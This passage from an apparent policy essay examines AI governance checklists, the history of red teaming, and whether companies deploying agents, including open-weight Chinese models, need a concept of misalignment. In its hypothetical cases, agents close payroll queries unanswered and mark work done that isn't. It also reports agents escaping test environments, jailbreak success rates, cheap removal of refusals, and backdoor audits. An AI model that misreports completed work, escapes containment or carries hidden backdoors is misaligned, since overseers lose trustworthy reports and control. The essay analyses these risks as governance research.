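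Rework also puts the maximum fine under the EU AI Act at 6% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission proposed that figure in 2021, but the final law allows up to 7%. The mistake is small, but it shows how vendors can spread outdated rules, since anyone who copies the guide into a company policy will copy the error too.

### Adopting a rule without changing the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, described what happens when an organisation adopts a practice because outsiders expect it. The practice makes the organisation look legitimate, which helps it survive whether or not the work improves. If the practice gets in the way, managers keep it on paper and let staff carry on as before. They also avoid inspecting the work closely, since that would expose the difference between the official practice and what staff do. Ali and colleagues found this separation,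 known as decoupling, among ethics workers at technology companies.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, see the same danger in AI. They draw on studies of industrial disasters and warn that organisations may carry out risk-management tasks for their own sake, whether or not they reduce risk. The payroll firm, for instance, might run its 50 test questions every quarter because the auditor asks for the results, then file them and change nothing.

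A difference in meaning causes another problem, which decoupling does not explain. In a decoupled company, people know what the policy requires and do something else. But a company can complete Netrix Global's checklist sincerely and thoroughly and still do nothing about misalignment. An auditor looking for a gap between policy and practice would find none, because the policy no longer covered misalignment.

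The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how a company's version of a rule can become the official one. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a survey of 346 American organisations to argue that civil rights law left employers unsure what compliance required. Many created special offices and written rules to show that they were complying. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) examines one of these practices, the internal grievance procedure. Personnel professionals promoted it as a protection against lawsuits before the courts had given them much reason to. Employers adopted it, and judges later began to count such procedures in employers' favour, so companies had helped to decide what the law required of them.

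Something similar may be starting with AI agents. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, asked for comments on sound practices for using AI in finance. The startup AIUC, in its *Response to Consultation*, recommended a documented assurance decision for each high-risk deployment, with outside assessors where a bank lacks the expertise. It illustrated the advice with numbered controls from AIUC-1.

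AIUC also wrote that regulators need not require a particular certificate, and much of its advice is sensible. But if regulators adopt the approach, banks may look for a ready-made way to follow it, and AIUC already sells one. The idea of safety in AIUC-1 could then become the accepted one in finance before anyone has measured whether certified agents do less harm.

### The privacy precedent

Privacy has already been through this process. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2011) interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. The officers had moved beyond a narrow concern with notices and consent forms, and treated privacy as respecting what customers expected. Bamberger and Mulligan credited this shift partly to the US Federal Trade Commission, which kept companies alert because it could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices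 without defining them all in advance. They also credited state laws that made companies announce data breaches, and a growing professional association through which privacy officers shared methods.

Ari Ezra Waldman talked to people closer to the products and was less encouraged. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he reported that many engineers understood privacy as giving users notice or keeping data secure, for example with encryption. The privacy officers' broader idea had often not reached them. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he used Edelman's theory to argue that companies' paperwork and the compliance software they bought could take the place of real protection.

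The findings are compatible, because privacy can mean much more to a company's privacy office than to its engineering team. Bamberger and Mulligan chose leading privacy officers, so their sample was probably better than average. Neither they nor Waldman measured how well companies protected people's information.

The privacy precedent suggests that a head of AI governance could understand misalignment while the developers hear only about prompt injection. Privacy also benefited from disclosure requirements. A company that leaks salary records may have to tell the people affected, and other companies learn from its embarrassment. But no law on frontier AI requires the company to tell anyone if the payroll agent closes 400 queries without answering them.

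### How red teaming reached the checklist

Red teaming began as a military exercise. During the Cold War, American planners had a "red" team play the Soviet side to test their plans against a thinking opponent. In the 1970s, US Air Force testers applied a similar idea to computers and broke into the Multics operating system to prove its weaknesses were real.

AI developers later used the name "red teaming" for testing language models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers make nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful replies from models of different sizes and kinds. Among the models Anthropic had trained on human feedback, it was harder to get harmful replies from the larger ones, while size made little difference for the other kinds.

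OpenAI went further before it released GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), more than 50 outside experts tested the model in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, also tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without help, and found that they could not do so effectively. In that test, the possible adversary was the model itself rather than a human attacker.

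| Stage | What the testers attacked | What changed from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War exercises | A military plan | Planners faced an opponent free to choose its methods |
| Multics, 1970s | Installed software | Gained proof that a weakness was real; lost the challenge to the plan as a whole |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Language models, through conversation | Gained enough attempts to compare models; lost the surrounding software and most of the expertise |
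| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-4, including its ability to act by itself | Gained experts and a test relevant to loss of control |
| Netrix Global's checklist | A company's own AI tool, through planted instructions | Gained the actual product; lost the test of what the model might do by itself |

Netrix Global's guide describes red teaming broadly, as attempts to steal data, bypass policies, produce harmful content or make an agent use its tools unsafely. It says high-risk deployments must be red-teamed, but its minimum checklist includes only prompt-injection tests. A company that ran only those tests could say it had red-teamed its product, and few customers would object, because people use the term loosely.

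The last stage also fixed a weakness in the earlier ones. OpenAI's experts could not have tested what happens when a hostile email reaches the payroll firm's inbox, because they had no access to it. But prompt injection involves an attacker, as the original military exercise did, which probably helped security teams adopt red teaming easily. No attacker is involved when the payroll agent closes unanswered queries, so a team that thinks of red teaming as playing the attacker has no obvious reason to test for that behavior.

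### The case for dividing the work

Companies might not need to worry about what the checklist lost if model providers deal with it. Providers would handle misalignment, and deployers would handle permissions and use. Similarly, a haulage company checks its tyres and its drivers' hours but leaves brake design to the manufacturer.

There are good reasons to leave problems like deception to the model's developer. Only the developer of a rented model can change its training, and one correction helps thousands of customers. A 60-person payroll firm would probably test for deception badly, and would have less time for work it can do well, such as removing the agent's permission to delete records. The experts surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues also held developers mainly responsible for most AI risks.

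The arrangement depends on the providers doing their part. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August 2026 asking the two companies to explain how agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Such incidents are awkward for the argument, but they do not refute it. If a manufacturer makes bad brakes, the usual answer is to regulate the manufacturer, and few people would ask the haulage company to redesign them.

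Failures that come from neither the developer nor the company using its model are a harder problem. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Boeing argued that a subsystem planned for its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in important ways in the new aircraft, nobody explained this to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A payroll firm that relies on a developer's laboratory tests similarly assumes that the model will perform as well with the firm's own tools, records and targets, although the developer did not test it with them.

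### Why deployers might need the idea

The payroll firm knows things that its provider does not, because it decides what the agent may do, keeps the logs and receives the complaints. AIUC points out that nobody can tell whether a deployed agent is under control by assessing only the underlying model. AIUC earns money from assessing deployments, but the point is true regardless.

Permissions cannot catch everything, either. In *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026), Raja Hassan Fayyaz of Shufti describes an agent that may handle payments of up to $5,000 and sends $4,000 that the account's owner never wanted. The example is telling because Shufti sells identity checks for AI agents. Someone at the company using the agent would still have to recognise that its aim had gone wrong.

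Existing incident forms make this easy to miss. AIUC proposes classifying failures as technical failures, control failures, misuse, unauthorised actions, erroneous actions or inadequate escalation. The payroll agent had permission to close queries, so a company would most likely record its 400 closures as erroneous actions, together with honest mistakes. An extra question about whether the system met its target in a way that nobody wanted would separate the two.

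If the answer is yes, the firm should keep a record that the developer can use. AIUC recommends logging what the agent received, which tools it used and with what permissions, and what happened next. It advises against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning.

Deployers therefore need only a little of what alignment researchers know, enough to recognise and report a suspicious case. But some companies would report every bug as misalignment, and the word could become as vague as "safety" sometimes is. Developers would also have to read the reports, which they are not obliged to do.

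Kroll and colleagues object to AI developers shifting responsibility for safety onto the people who build and use products with their models. A reporting form could be misused in this way, but it need not be if developers remain responsible for the repair. On balance, it makes sense to leave repairing misalignment to developers, but not noticing it, because a developer cannot correct a behavior that appears only in payroll software if payroll firms keep recording it as a bug.

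### Companies that download their models

Both arguments assume that there is a provider to report to, but a company that uses an open-weight model may not have one. It downloads the model's weights, runs them on servers it controls and can train them further on its own data, without contacting the developer.

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen called such models cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the main repository of open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

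IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what three companies told the investigators. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

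Airbnb and DoorDash said that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. The developer therefore has no part in the division of labour once a company has downloaded the model. It does not monitor how Airbnb uses the model and cannot correct a fault on Airbnb's servers. Further training may also change the model's behaviour, so the developer's original tests may no longer describe it. A later user can undo the developer's work cheaply. Bot Mutiny reports that somebody deliberately cut the refusal rate of one Chinese model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

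Defenders of the division can reply that the developer did its part before release and a sensible company will choose a model that others have tested. Anyone can test open weights, and government testers have done so. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner cited a finding that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for similar American models. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

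These results could help a company choose a supplier, but they are about DeepSeek. The letter nevertheless told Airbnb that Qwen had "identical structural vulnerabilities", because Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese rules. It cited no test of Qwen. Tests of one company's model are weak evidence about another's, and weaker evidence still about a version that Airbnb has customised.

The letter also shows that leaving misalignment to the provider works only if the provider and the deployer want the same behaviour. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". A model that withholds facts for this reason does something its developer intended and Airbnb did not.

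The committees' requests to Airbnb read like a demanding security questionnaire. The committees asked whether Airbnb had independently evaluated the weights before using them, and whether anyone had audited them for backdoors, hidden ways of sending out data, or deliberately weakened guardrails. If there had been no audit, they wanted to know whether Airbnb had at least discussed one. These questions all concern a hostile supplier, not unintended tendencies that the model picked up in training. The House Homeland Security Committee came closer to addressing such tendencies in the November report, which warned that the models' behaviour could differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

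The concept of misalignment is more useful to a company that runs its own copy of a model than to the payroll firm, because the company can keep the version fixed, replay an incident under changed conditions and retrain the model. It may also have to live with a fault for some time. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, although it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately.

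The concept would be less useful to companies that buy products like Cursor. Before the independent developer's discovery, a customer who asked which company had trained Composer 2 might well have heard only about Anysphere. With the committees' proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, such customers would at least know whose tests to look for.

There is little sign so far that ignorance of misalignment has hurt these companies. Neither IANS nor Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports harm to customers of Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, told Smalley that companies would always ignore security and safety to save money at the start. If he is right, teaching them about misalignment will achieve little unless customers or insurers also ask about it.

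### What would count against each side

If the same harm recurred across companies and nobody connected the cases, that would be strong evidence against the division of labour. Suppose 40 companies run agents on the same model with sensible permissions, and each finds that its agent sometimes marks work as done when it isn't. All 40 treat this as a bug, rewrite their instructions and tell nobody, and the developer's tests miss it. Every company would have done its assigned job, but the model would still have the fault. Another sign against the division would be developers continuing to learn about serious tendencies mainly from customers who had recognised them.

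Researchers could test whether deployers need the concept by adding a question about unwanted ways of meeting a target to the incident form for a random half of a group of companies, and giving the rest the usual form. If the first half's reports did not help developers reproduce more faults, or if nearly all the reported cases came from badly chosen targets that ordinary debugging would have found, companies could leave the concept to specialists.

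With open-weight models, it matters who finds the faults that come from training. The committees' letter to Airbnb describes one such fault, in which politically sensitive terms made DeepSeek's models more likely to write insecure code. CrowdStrike, a security company, found it. If outside testers keep finding such faults before users do, they may be able to take over much of the missing provider's work, and ordinary deployers will have less need for the concept of misalignment. If the faults turn up mostly in versions that companies have trained further, outside testers will rarely see them, and those companies will have to look for misalignment themselves.
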